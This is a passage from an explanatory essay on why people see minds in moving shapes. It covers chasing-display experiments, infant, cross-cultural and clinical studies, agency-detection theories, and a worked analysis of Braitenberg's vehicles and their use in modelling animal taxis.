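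The pointing darts clearly look like hunters, and the experiments showed that this impression changes what people do even when they have a reason to ignore it. Darts that only seemed to be hunting made people worse at detecting a shape that really was in pursuit. When people moved a disc through the display themselves, they also tended to keep away from the pointing darts.

Viewers who report a hunt have over-attributed, because the darts were not hunting. But these viewers are partly right, since the program does connect every dart to the disc. Each dart has to register where the disc is in order to point at it, and "They are all keeping an eye on it" would be a fair loose description of that rule. The viewers' error is to add a pursuit, which they seem to do because of their experience of things that point, or perhaps because of a much older readiness to treat being faced as a threat.

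Scholl and his colleagues later tested whether the darts affected performance on tasks in which they had no role. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, had people use a cursor to collect "food" dots that appeared one after another. People collected the food less efficiently when the darts turned to face the cursor. In the work that Bownds reports, people played a matching game, clicking on pairs of panels to reveal short animations. In four experiments, they remembered the positions of wolfpack animations better than those of control animations.

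### Where people draw the line

An average limit such as 30° can hide large differences between viewers. Varrier and colleagues set out to measure the limit for each person separately, using displays with only two dots. They converted chasing subtlety into *chase directness*, defined as (180° − subtlety) / 180°. A directness of 0 means that the pursuer moves in random directions, and 1 means that it goes straight for the other dot.

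Participants watched six-second animations at seven levels of directness and moved a slider between "moving independently" and "chasing". The researchers call the plot of a person's average rating against directness a *social tuning curve*. For about 90% of participants, an S-shaped curve fitted much better than a straight line, with ratings that stayed low, climbed in the middle and levelled off. In a second task, two dots wandered and then charged at each other, at speeds that varied up to sixfold between animations. Participants rated how much the dots were playing or fighting, and a straight line fitted better for about 91% of them. People seem to have something like a threshold for seeing a chase, while an encounter looks steadily more hostile as it gets faster.

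The curves differed from person to person, but each person's curve had largely kept its shape when they came back a month or two later. Two people can therefore watch the same pair of dots and consistently disagree about whether one is chasing the other.

The researchers told all participants that the dots stood for children in a public park whose identities an algorithm had concealed. They wanted participants to take the dots as alive throughout, so that only the impression of an interaction would vary. The curves therefore do not measure when a dot starts to look alive. The researchers concede that the story made people readier to see play. But in pilot experiments without the story, participants' own descriptions of the animations also ranged from unconnected to social and from playful to aggressive.

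In nearly all of this research, people watch a chase without taking part. Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Agency boosts sensitivity to social interactions through active information seeking*, let 268 participants control one of two dots with a mouse and say whether the other was chasing it. They answered "chasing" on 58.0% of these trials and 54.1% of the trials they only watched. When they controlled a dot, the other dot also didn't have to move toward it as directly for them to answer "chasing" as often as "moving independently".

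About seven months later, 108 of them returned and watched recordings of the trials in which they had steered. The difference was smaller but did not disappear, although the dots moved exactly as before. However, steering provides evidence that watching does not, because someone who decides to swerve knows when she swerved and can check whether the other dot responds. Liang and colleagues emphasize this themselves. Participants who moved across or towards the other dot, as if to test it, needed slightly less directness than those who only fled.

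The researchers describe both percentages as a bias towards seeing social interaction, because they are above 50%. I think this comparison is misleading, since only the lowest of the seven levels contains no pursuit. At the other six, the program steers the pursuer towards its target, however loosely. A perfect detector would have answered "chasing" on about 86% of the trials, so participants missed far more chases than they wrongly reported.

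If people answer "chasing" on slightly more than half the trials, and the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the typical person must switch answers near the middle of the scale. At that point the pursuer can stray by roughly 90°, three times the 30° limit from 2009. The most likely reason is that a viewer with two dots has only one pair to consider and knows that a chase is one of the two possible answers, whereas a viewer watching a crowd has to find the pair first.

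### Seen or inferred

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people see that the darts are hunting, just as they see that the darts are black. Others hold that people see only shapes and movements, and then very quickly think that this is a hunt. Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, argues that animacy is perceptual, and that we perceive agents and their behaviour. The question matters for deciding when attribution is a mistake, because a viewer can have a visual experience of a hunt without accepting that there is one, whereas if the hunt is a thought, she has already gone some way towards accepting it.

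Researchers who think that viewers see the shapes as alive, rather than infer it, usually argue that the impression arises quickly and without effort, persists when the viewer knows that the shapes are not alive, and affects tasks to which it is irrelevant. They attribute the impression to vision because, they argue, vision has these properties and reasoning does not.

The last premise is the weakest. A literate adult who is shown the word "red" printed in green ink and asked for the colour of the ink will read the word at once, whether she wants to or not, and this will slow her answer. Reading is a learned skill that involves meaning, yet it has all three properties. These properties show that a process is automatic, but not necessarily that it is visual.

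Support for the premise about speed is also mixed. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that each added shape slows the search for a chase twice as much as it slows the search for objects of the same colour. Adding shapes would hardly slow the search if a chase stood out as a red dot does among green ones. The paper concludes that viewers must search through the possible pairs with effort. Liang and colleagues expected people to answer "chasing" faster than "moving independently", but found no consistent difference.

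Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*, used playback speed to separate what people see in a clip from what they work out. They reasoned that perception works within a window of about three seconds, and that playing a scene at half speed would stretch important movements beyond it. Participants did a visual search while clips played at normal or half speed, then answered a surprise question. Slowing the clips made people worse at choosing a verb such as "stalk" or "argue" for what the shapes had done, but no worse at working out which of three food trucks a figure preferred. This suggests that vision contributes more to recognising an action than to working out a preference. But slowing a clip also slows the shapes, and speed is itself a cue, so a fight at half speed may simply look like a game.

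The impression's persistence despite what viewers know is more convincing evidence. The darts still look like a pack to viewers who know that a program moves them at random, just as an optical illusion persists after someone measures the lines. The paddle and the leash do change the impression, but they are visible in the display, so vision could take them into account without using the viewer's beliefs. The details that matter are also ones that a reasoner would be unlikely to choose, since few people asked to define a chase would exclude a wolf that strays by 40°.

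What people report can depend on what they believe and on what they think the experimenter wants. In a review, Parovel points out that ratings and free descriptions cannot separate automatic vision from later reasoning about the same movement. Varrier and colleagues accept this and define social perception as whatever their participants report, whether it comes from vision or reasoning.

That is why the effects on other tasks are such important evidence. Participants who guess the purpose of a study can easily give higher ratings to please the experimenter, but they would have little reason to fail to detect a chase or to collect less food. The tendency to keep away from the pointing darts is less convincing, because participants who guess the purpose can easily steer around them.

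Even so, an effect on performance need not come from the impression of life. Darts that point at a disc form lines converging on it, while rotated darts form something more like rings around it. The converging lines might draw attention to the disc, and away from a real chase elsewhere, even if the viewer's visual system registers nothing as alive. The version with eyes makes this less likely to be the full explanation, though eyes direct attention too. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* describes a computer model that predicts people's speed and accuracy in detecting chases from how they distribute their attention, and calls the mechanisms of chase detection poorly understood.

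Boger and Firestone, in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, found a way to rule out most explanations of this kind for still pictures. They used images that look like one thing upright and another when rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot. The dog and the boot consist of the same pixels, so they have the same texture and curvature. In one experiment, participants searched for a target picture among others. They found it 108 milliseconds sooner when it was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when all the pictures were of one kind. In a larger experiment with 145 participants, the advantage was about 76 milliseconds for the pictures and almost zero for their blank silhouettes. Written words such as "dog" and "boot" gave no advantage either.

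In its assessment of an early version of *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, the journal eLife asked for the claim to be "tempered", partly because other differences in meaning might explain the effect. It later assessed a version with an additional experiment and called the evidence convincing. Boger and Firestone acknowledge that all their animals are natural and all their objects man-made, so that difference could explain the effect. Recognising a dog from its picture also differs from seeing life in a featureless dot. The same reservation applies to *Adaptation of Perceived Animacy from Biological Motion*, a preprint that infers a "life motion detector" from the after-effects of watching human figures walk.

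Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, propose that both sides are partly right. In their model, vision searches the whole display at once for movements that look directed at a goal, and a separate process then selects among them and infers what the shapes intend. If only the selection is limited, that could explain why a chase in a crowd takes effort to find but is hard to ignore once found. It would also mean that the impression of "hunting" comes partly from vision and partly from inference. Vision would supply the impression that the darts are directed at the disc, and they do point at it. The viewer would then infer an intention to catch the disc, which is not in the program.

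## Who sees minds in moving shapes, and why

If seeing a hunt takes both vision and inference, some viewers might have only one. Nearly all the viewers described so far were students or other adults who had probably grown up with cartoons. Researchers have also tested babies, villagers in the Amazon, people with rare brain damage, autistic people and monkeys to find out how widespread seeing minds in moving shapes is.

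### Infants

Babies cannot describe a film, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. Infants gradually look less at an event as it repeats, and look longer when something seems new to them. György Gergely and colleagues used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). One-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. In one test the small circle still jumped, and in the other it moved straight to the large circle.

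The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the familiar movement. If they had noticed only the path, they should have looked longer at the straight line. A second group, who had watched the same jump while the barrier stood out of the way, showed no difference. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the first group took the large circle to be the small circle's goal and expected the small circle to get there by the shortest available route.

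Their title refers to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as acting rationally on its beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack found the data interesting but thought they did not support this interpretation, and suspected that much of the procedure was "window dressing". Two of the original researchers, Csibra and Gergely (1998), later proposed a more modest interpretation in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. They argue that an infant could form the expectation from the barrier and the end point alone, as she herself sees them, without supposing that the circle knows about the barrier or wants anything. If they are right, one-year-olds attribute goals to shapes without yet attributing minds to them. The experiment also does not show that the expectation is innate, because one-year-olds have spent months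 watching people walk round furniture.

Infants respond to other cues too. Beier and Carey (2013) describe studies in which infants seemed to treat an unfamiliar object as an agent after merely watching it respond to an experimenter. They also discuss John Watson's suggestion that babies from four months prefer things that respond to them often but not every time, and that this preference directs them towards people, since a parent, unlike a rattle, does not respond every time.

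A more famous experiment seemed to show that infants also judge shapes by how they treat each other. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants were then offered both characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

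Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, notes that infants may have liked the helper simply because they associated it with a happy event, since the climber jumped excitedly after the helper got it to the top. In one later study, infants could be swayed to prefer the hinderer if the climber jumped after being pushed down. Hamlin (2015) replied that the climber's eyes in that study did not stay fixed on the top of the hill, so the infants may not have known where it was trying to go.

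Then 37 laboratories ran the experiment together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports results from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, of whom 49% chose the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, and 56% of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. The preference is therefore absent at this age, or much weaker than the first small samples suggested.

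Without a preference for the helper, researchers cannot cite it as evidence that babies knew what the climber wanted. But the failure to find one does not show that they did not know, since a baby may understand that the climber is trying to reach the top without preferring whoever helped. The failure also does not affect the result of the experiment with the circle and the barrier, which measured what infants expected rather than whom they liked.

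### Berlin and the Amazon

Heider and Simmel's shapes were pieces of cardboard, so there is no correct answer about what they wanted. Barrett, Todd and colleagues made displays that did have correct answers for *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (2005). Pairs of people in Berlin sat in separate rooms and each used a mouse to move an arrowhead on a shared screen. The researchers told them to chase, fight, court, follow, guard or play, without explaining how. A third person watched the arrowheads and guessed which activity the pair had been given, and all three earned a Deutschmark for each correct guess. From the 40 recordings of each activity, the researchers kept the four that judges had recognised best.

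Twelve other adults in Berlin then picked the correct intention from six options 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. For a simpler test, the researchers replaced the arrowheads with dots, cut the clips to 20 seconds and offered two answers. They gave it to German children and adults, and to Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in Amazonian Ecuador. The Shuar viewers had seen televisions and computers on visits to town, but many were surprised to see dots moving on a screen.

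| | German children aged 3 to 5 (36) | German adults (40) | Shuar adults (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (chance is 50%) | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Wrongly chose "chasing" | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Wrongly chose "fighting" | 41% | 15% | 12% |
| Wrongly chose "following" | 44% | 13% | 14% |
| Wrongly chose "playing" | 44% | 29% | 35% |

The lower rows show how often viewers chose each answer when it was offered but wrong. The three-year-olds did no better than chance, but the four-year-olds were right 64% of the time.

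The Shuar results are good evidence that the German players did not rely on conventions that only other Germans would recognise, but weaker evidence that the Shuar would see minds in moving dots without prompting. A question like "Are the two dots chasing or playing?" assumes that the dots are doing something, as did Heider and Simmel's questions to their second group. The researchers had also chosen the clearest recordings, so the 80% is higher than it would have been for typical ones. A viewer who correctly answered "chasing" was not over-attributing, because one person in Berlin really had been chasing another.

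Barrett and colleagues call their conclusion about universality tentative because they compared only two cultures. *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* adds evidence from the Kreung of Cambodia, who recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride in Western displays, but not love. But those displays showed points of light on moving human bodies, which give a viewer far more information than two dots do.

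### People with brain damage

In 2004 Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs showed the Heider–Simmel film to S.M., a woman who had lost almost all of her amygdala to a rare disease. The amygdala, a structure deep in each half of the brain, is important for noticing what matters socially and emotionally. According to Waytz, Cacioppo and colleagues in *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, S.M. described the film almost entirely as moving shapes. But when Heberlein and Adolphs asked her questions that treated the shapes as people with personalities, she answered in those terms without difficulty. She also described a dog much as other people would.

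S.M. could see the movements, because she described them, and she had the social knowledge and vocabulary to interpret them. But she did not apply that knowledge to the shapes until somebody suggested it. This is the clearest evidence that attributing agency is separable from both ordinary vision and knowledge of minds. It is less clear whether the triangles looked alive to her, because she may have had that impression and not thought it worth mentioning in a free description.

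Waytz and colleagues tested three more women, whose damage was mostly limited to one part of the amygdala. The women watched 12 short films in which two triangles drifted about, chased and fought, or acted out plots such as one persuading or seducing the other. They used mental terms about as much as 14 healthy viewers did, but their descriptions fitted the intended plots less well. S.M. may have responded differently because her damage was more extensive. The films could also explain the difference, since viewers who see both plain drifting and a seduction can easily tell that the seduction is meant to be social.

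In another study, the three women rated how far various things had minds, intentions or emotions. They gave lower ratings than 93 healthy women to technology in general, to a robot and to gadgets that worked predictably. Waytz and colleagues concluded that the damage reduces attribution to things without obvious social cues. The evidence is thin. They calculated that about one in six random groups of three healthy women would have rated technology or the robot even lower on average, and about one in twelve would have done so for the gadgets. Two of the three patients are also identical twins with the same scores on all three measures.

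Conditions other than amygdala damage can produce a description like S.M.'s. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* reports on ML, a man with a memory disorder who used no animate nouns for the shapes and mentioned no inner states. His performance on several standard tests of understanding other people's minds was normal or only mildly impaired.

### Autistic viewers

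Ami Klin turned the 1944 film into a test, the Social Attribution Task, and in 2000 published results from 60 adolescents and adults. Forty were autistic or had Asperger syndrome, all with normal verbal intelligence. This group mentioned only about a quarter of the film's social elements, and a third of what they attributed to the shapes was unrelated to the plot.

A viewer who scores low on this test may still see minds in the shapes. Abell, Happé and Frith also reported in 2000 that autistic children often credited triangles with mental states that did not suit the animation. The scoring takes the film-makers' plot as the correct answer, and the film-makers were presumably not autistic. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults make triangle animations. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising what the autistic animators had meant than what the non-autistic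 animators had meant. If films like Heider's work partly as communication, some of the difference that Klin found may come from a mismatch between film-makers and viewers.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Brain Responses Underlying Anthropomorphism, Agency, and Social Attribution in Autism Spectrum Disorder* summarises three imaging studies in which brain regions associated with thinking about minds responded less in autistic adults who watched such films. Yet autistic people do not generally avoid attributing minds to objects. *Imagining Others’ Minds* discusses a survey by White and Remington in which 56% of autistic adults reported personifying objects. It suggests that perceiving moving objects in mental terms may differ from explicitly ascribing mental states to them, in which case a person could do the second without the first.

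### Monkeys

People look longer at each point when they watch triangles deceive or persuade one another than when they watch triangles drift. Schafroth and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, looked for this pattern in monkeys and did not find it. Monkeys follow moving objects well, so if the result is right, a visual system much like ours is not enough to make a viewer see intentions in moving shapes.

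The researchers tested only a few monkeys. They calculated that three would be enough to detect the effect, but only if it was as large in monkeys as in people. They consider it a bigger limitation that the plots include human kinds of mocking and seduction, which monkeys do not practise. A chase might mean more to them. Longer fixations are also only a sign of attribution, even in people, and a monkey might recognise a pursuer without staring at it.

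### Missed predators and false alarms

One explanation of the habit is that it kept our ancestors alive, because mistaking the wind for a leopard wastes a little energy, but failing to notice a real leopard can be fatal. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, whom Waytz and colleagues quote, called our tendency to overestimate "animacy and humanity in the world" a cognitive default. Others call the supposed mechanism *hyperactive agency detection*.

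Suppose that an animal loses 1 unit by running away, which always works, and 100 units by ignoring a predator, and that predators cause 2 of every 100 rustles in the grass. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always runs loses 100 units, while one that never runs loses 200. Running is better, although 98 of the 100 runs are unnecessary. An animal should run when the probability of a predator is greater than the loss from running divided by the loss from ignoring a predator, which here is 1 in 100. If predators cause only 1 rustle in 200, the animal does better to stay and eat.

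The arithmetic is correct, but it is about how to act, and an animal can run from every rustle while accurately estimating that 98% of them are harmless. The theory explains why people see agents that are not there only if evolution built the caution into perception instead of into the decision to run. Even then, a predator alarm would need to register only that something dangerous is near, which does not require seeing a jealous man and a frightened girl in two triangles and a disc.

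Barrett and colleagues' data allow a partial test of the theory, since a viewer who fears missing a predator should say "chasing" too often. With six answers to choose from, German adults wrongly chose "chasing" 7% of the time, a higher rate than for most other answers, and the researchers take this as support for the theory. But both the German and the Shuar groups wrongly chose "playing" even more often, and mistaking a hunt for a game is the error that, according to the theory, viewers should avoid. In the two-choice test, German adults also missed 27% of the chases, compared with 18% of the other clips. The children were least likely to say "chasing" wrongly, though the researchers suspect that many did not know the German word *verfolgen*.

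Every one of those clips showed two real agents, so none of the errors involved seeing an agent where there was none. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, where some of the dots were not pursuing anything, people missed far more chases than they falsely reported. But missing a dot isn't dangerous, and the bias might appear only when people are afraid. Maij, van Schie and van Elk tested this in experiments published in 2019 and found little sign that threat makes people detect more agents. The theory plausibly explains why such a bias could have evolved, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

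### Knowledge, prediction and company

Waytz and colleagues contrast Guthrie's view that people attribute agency by default with the view that something has to trigger the attribution. The best-known version of the second view comes from Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how much a person humanises an object.

The first is knowledge. We know more about being human than about being anything else, and we use that knowledge when a thing looks or moves like a person. For instance, people attribute more of a mind to robots with a human shape and to things that move at a human speed.

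People also want to understand and predict what is around them, and Harris (2020) explains that this makes them more likely to attribute a mind to something when it does not work as intended. Someone who decides that the printer is in a bad mood has an explanation for the paper jam and some idea of what to expect next. Researchers test this by describing the same gadget in two ways. One such gadget is Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away so its owner has to get up to turn it off. People attribute more of a mind to these gadgets when the description makes them sound unpredictable.

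The third factor is the need for company, which leads lonely people to find it in pets, gadgets and gods.

This theory is better than the predator theory at explaining why the same person humanises one thing and not another, and why people differ. It fits the film in some respects. Marañes and colleagues' viewers described more social behaviour after the suggestion to imagine the shapes as humans made their knowledge of humans more available. Heider and Simmel's remark that motives make a changing scene stable is close to the idea of a need to predict. S.M.'s case also fits, if she had knowledge of humans but nothing in the film triggered it.

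The need for company is harder to test as an explanation because it can fit opposite results. Many autistic adults personify objects, and one could say this is because they look for company where it is easier to find. If they rarely personified objects, one could say they had less desire for company.

The wolfpack displays are a stricter test because only the pointing darts seem to hunt, even though the rotated darts move just as unpredictably and viewers are equally lonely watching either kind. The need to predict and the need for company therefore cannot explain the difference. Knowledge might, since people know that hunters face their prey. But viewers still get the impression when they know about the program, so this knowledge would have to work separately from their beliefs about the display.

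## Braitenberg's vehicles: how wiring produces fear, aggression and love

Unlike the wolfpack darts, Braitenberg's vehicles have their own built-in rules. The early ones have so few wires that a reader can work out on paper what each will do. His book describes fourteen types, in order of increasing complexity.

### One sensor and one motor

Vehicle 1 has a single sensor at the front and a single motor at the back. The motor runs faster when the sensor detects more of some quantity, such as warmth. The vehicle cannot steer, so it goes straight until a bump or a patch of uneven friction pushes it off course.

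Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 cm per second over a warm floor and 2 cm per second over a cool one. It takes 10 seconds to cross a metre of warm floor and 50 seconds to cross a metre of cool floor, so someone who looked in from time to time would usually find it somewhere cool. Course notes from Sarah Lawrence College say that it appears to "like" cold regions and "dislike" hot ones, but it spends longer in the cold only because it moves more slowly there, and it never turns towards cold places.

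Brown University's *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* quotes Braitenberg's prediction that readers would call Vehicle 1 "ALIVE", because they have "never seen a particle of dead matter move around quite like that". Tremoulet and Feldman's later experiment with a single dot supports this guess.

### Two sensors and two motors

Vehicles 2a, 3a and 3b have the same two sensors and two motors as 2b. When one wheel turns faster than the other, the vehicle curves towards the slower side. If vL and vR are the speeds of the left and right wheels, and b is the distance between them, then:

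speed = (vL + vR) / 2

turning rate = (vR − vL) / b

The turning rate is in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees), and a positive value means a turn to the left.

In this example, b is 10 cm and a lamp is ahead of the vehicle and to its left, so the left sensor reads 5 and the right one reads 3. An excitatory connection drives a wheel at a speed equal to the sensor's reading, in centimetres per second. An inhibitory connection drives it at 10 minus the reading, because a motor must already be running for a signal to slow it down. Nearer the lamp, the left and right readings rise to 9 and 7.

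In vehicle 2b, the connections are excitatory and crossed, so the left sensor drives the right wheel. The right wheel turns at 5 cm per second and the left at 3. The vehicle moves at 4 cm per second and turns left, towards the lamp, at (5 − 3) / 10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. When the readings reach 9 and 7, it still turns left at the same rate, but its speed has doubled to 8 cm per second.

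In vehicle 3a, the connections are inhibitory and do not cross. The left wheel turns at 10 − 5 = 5 cm per second and the right at 10 − 3 = 7, so it also turns left at 0.2 radians per second. The direction is the same because uncrossing the wires reverses the turn and making them inhibitory reverses it again. But vehicle 3a slows from 6 cm per second far from the lamp to 2 cm per second near it.

The same arithmetic gives the other two vehicles:

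| Vehicle | Connections | Turn (radians per second) | Speed at readings 5 and 3 | Speed at readings 9 and 7 | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | uncrossed, excitatory | 0.2 right, away from lamp | 4 cm/s | 8 cm/s | coward |
| 2b | crossed, excitatory | 0.2 left, towards lamp | 4 cm/s | 8 cm/s | aggressive |
| 3a | uncrossed, inhibitory | 0.2 left, towards lamp | 6 cm/s | 2 cm/s | loves |
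| 3b | crossed, inhibitory | 0.2 right, away from lamp | 6 cm/s | 2 cm/s | explorer |

The vehicles that show "aggression" and "love" both turn towards the lamp, and differ here only in how their speed changes with distance from it. The coward and the explorer differ in the same way. The coward rushes away from the lamp and then slows down, while the explorer leaves slowly and speeds up.

Braitenberg used emotional words quite systematically. In the passages that the University of Sussex notes reproduce, he says that 2a and 2b both "DISLIKE" sources and that 3a and 3b both "LIKE" them. A vehicle can therefore approach a source it dislikes or leave one it likes. Vehicle 2b dislikes the lamp and drives at it "as if it wanted to destroy" it, while 3b likes the lamp but turns away because it "keeps an eye open for other, perhaps stronger sources". Vehicle 3a stays near the lamp "in quiet admiration".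 A vehicle "likes" whatever slows it down, just as Vehicle 1 "likes" the cold. The sign of the connections determines whether a vehicle likes or dislikes a source, and the sign together with whether the connections cross determines whether it approaches or leaves.

These two facts about the wiring justify choosing "fear" over the other three words, but not everything "fear" normally implies. Someone who is afraid of a dog expects it to bite, and stays afraid for a while after it has gone. Vehicle 2a has nothing that could be an expectation, and the lamp stops affecting it as soon as its sensor readings fall to zero.

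### Where the labels fail

If the lamp is exactly ahead of the coward, both sensors give the same reading. When both read 4, both wheels turn at 4 and the vehicle goes straight on. As it gets closer and the readings rise to 8, it goes twice as fast, and it drives into the lamp. Crossing the wires makes no difference when the readings are equal, so on this course the coward does exactly what the aggressive vehicle does. The lover and the explorer are also indistinguishable from each other, since both slow down in front of the lamp.

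A real coward with enough room would almost always swerve before hitting the lamp. If the lamp is very slightly to the left, giving readings of 5.1 on the left and 4.9 on the right, the coward turns right at 0.02 radians per second. This puts the lamp further to its left, which increases the difference between the readings and makes it turn faster. The aggressive vehicle would turn towards the lamp, reducing the difference. In *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives*, Iñaki Rañó analysed the vehicles as a system of differential equations and found that the coward's course towards a source is unstable whatever the shape of the light's contours. Someone who knew only that the vehicle was a coward would have no reason to expect the rare crash, but could predict both outcomes from the wiring.

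Vehicle 3a also needs a bright enough lamp, because it stops only where both readings reach 10. If the readings never go above 9, even right beside the lamp, its wheels always turn at 1 cm per second or more and it cannot stay. More generally, Rañó notes that a type 3 vehicle keeps moving unless its wheel speed falls to zero at some stimulus level it can find. Rañó's *Results on the Convergence of Braitenberg Vehicle 3a* (2014) shows that even a vehicle that can stop may oscillate on the way or repeat a closed path. Permanent love therefore depends on whether the lamp is bright enough to stop the motors, and on where the vehicle starts.

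According to the Sussex notes, the explorer comes to rest facing away from the lamp. It seems unlikely to stay there, because the slightest drift away lowers both readings, which speeds up both motors and takes the vehicle further away. Shaikh and Rañó (2020), in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience*, describe the explorer as accelerating, which agrees with the arithmetic above. The lover and the explorer are also easy to mix up in print. In *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives*, the simulated paths labelled 3a all leave the source and those labelled 3b arrive at it, the reverse of Rañó's own analysis.

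### The aggressive vehicle's path

Rañó's equations replace the two sensor readings with a smooth field of light. Let S be the strength of the light midway between the sensors, F the rule that converts light into wheel speed, and δ the distance between the sensors. Then, approximately:

speed = F(S)

turning rate = ± (δ / b) × (how steeply F(S) rises towards the vehicle's left)

The plus sign applies to crossed wires and the minus sign to uncrossed ones. The first equation means that a single sensor in the middle would be enough to set the speed. The second means that a vehicle with sensors further apart turns more sharply, so its "character" depends on its body shape as well as its wiring.

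The equations predict a more complicated path for the aggressive vehicle than a direct attack. The radius of a turn is the speed divided by the turning rate. In the worked case, the radius is 20 cm at first and 40 cm nearer the lamp, so the vehicle turns less tightly as it approaches, which can make the lamp harder to hit. Beside a real lamp, the difference between the readings would probably grow as well, which would tighten the turn again. Rañó's *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources* (2012) found "complex and unexpected trajectories" around even a single point of light, and some of the possible paths circle the source repeatedly.

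Rañó proved in *The bio-inspired chaotic robot* that if the sensors are as far apart as the wheels, vehicle 2b moves exactly like a particle sliding without friction in a well whose depth at each point is ½F². The well is deepest where the light is brightest. The particle moves fastest at the bottom, goes up the other side, slows down near the rim and comes back. It can never come to rest at the bottom, because it loses no energy. In some wells its path is chaotic, so two particles released at almost the same place soon follow very different paths.

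Nobody would call a marble aggressive for crossing the bottom of a bowl at high speed. But a viewer who saw only a moving dot could not tell the marble's path from the vehicle's, so the path alone cannot justify calling the vehicle aggressive and not the marble. Unlike the marble, the vehicle uses a battery and would behave differently if someone covered one of its sensors. If these differences are what justify a mental word, an observer cannot tell whether the word applies just by watching.

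Rañó also built a version of the aggressive vehicle that avoids hitting things. His robot responded to free space instead of light, using a laser scanner to detect how much there was on each side and driving towards the side with more. In a fenced arena 5.3 metres square with a square obstacle in the middle, it drove 27 laps round the obstacle, always in the same direction. Anyone watching would probably have called the robot careful, even though it was wired like vehicle 2b, so whether crossed excitatory wires look like aggression depends on what the sensors detect.

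Behaviour becomes richer when vehicles sense other vehicles. Hotton and Yoshimi (2024), in *The Open Dynamics of Braitenberg Vehicles*, analyse pairs that respond to each other and can meander and wind around. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024), the book took ten years and devotes about 250 pages to patterns that Braitenberg introduced in 32. Such pairs are also closer than single vehicles to Heider and Simmel's film, in which each figure seems to move in response to the others.

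Braitenberg reported no experiments with observers. His introduction, quoted by benjamin-asdf on a website of vehicle simulations, calls the book "an exercise in fictional science". When he writes "you would say" and "you will have no difficulty giving names", he is predicting the response of a reader who has just learned how the vehicle works and is about to be given the name. Later demonstrations often supply the name too. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality*, a project for school students in Zürich, offers films of real vehicles titled "Fear", "Love" and "Aggression". Without a title, someone who watches a vehicle circle a lamp might call it aggressive, but might equally call it curious or compare it to a moth. An experiment with viewers is needed to find out what they would call it, since the equations determine only its movement.

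### The same wiring in animals

Biologists use the neutral word *taxis* for steering towards or away from a stimulus, and they have found the vehicles useful as models of it. Shaikh and Rañó describe work by Gomez-Marin and colleagues on how fruit flies find the source of a smell. Their model of a larva had inhibitory, uncrossed connections, the wiring Braitenberg called love. It wandered when there was no smell, slowed where the smell was strong and eventually stopped, as larvae do on ripe fruit. Their model of an adult had excitatory, crossed connections, the wiring Braitenberg called aggression, and it overshot the source in spirals like those of flying flies. The researchers did not need the words love and aggression; they used the models to test whether the animals have to compare the smell on their two sides to find its source.

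*Rapid threat assessment in the Drosophila thermosensory system* uses a vehicle that combines crossed and uncrossed wires. Its wheels are 0.75 mm apart, about the width of a fly, and it has a base speed of 5 mm per second plus some random noise. Each wheel receives the signal from the sensor on its own side, multiplied by a weight wI, and the signal from the opposite sensor, multiplied by a weight wC. If hL and hR are the signals from the left and right sensors, then apart from the noise:

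speed = base speed + (wI + wC) × (hL + hR) / 2

turning rate = (wC − wI) × (hL − hR) / b

Braitenberg's four characters are special cases of a vehicle with two adjustable weights, wI and wC. Setting wI to 1 and wC to 0 gives the coward, and swapping these values gives the aggressive vehicle. Setting wI to −1 and wC to 0 gives the lover, and swapping these gives the explorer. If the two weights are equal, the vehicle does not steer and behaves like Vehicle 1. Changing the weights gradually could turn a coward into an aggressor, with intermediate vehicles that Braitenberg does not name.

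Real animals also behave in ways that a simple vehicle would not, whatever its settings. Franks, Vondriska and colleagues (2025), in *Observation and simulation of chemically mediated searches in marine zooplankton*, filmed tiny parasitic crustaceans and coral larvae in water that smelled of fish or algae. The crustaceans moved for 3.8 seconds on average, rested for about 2, and set off again. This did not fit a simple vehicle, which always responds in the same way to the same sensor reading, so the researchers gave theirs an energy reserve that runs down during movement and refills during rest. For the coral larvae, they added random movement and a quantity called "vigilance" that multiplies the response to the smell. Vigilance decays from 1 towards 0 and jumps back to 1 at random moments.

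The simulated paths looked similar to the real ones. This is modest evidence, because the researchers could not measure how the smell was distributed in the water and say they were not trying to replicate the behaviour strictly. But they use "vigilance" differently from how Braitenberg uses "aggressive". "Vigilance" refers to a number inside the model that can vary while the smell stays the same, and that number changes what the vehicle does next.

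### Values and decisions

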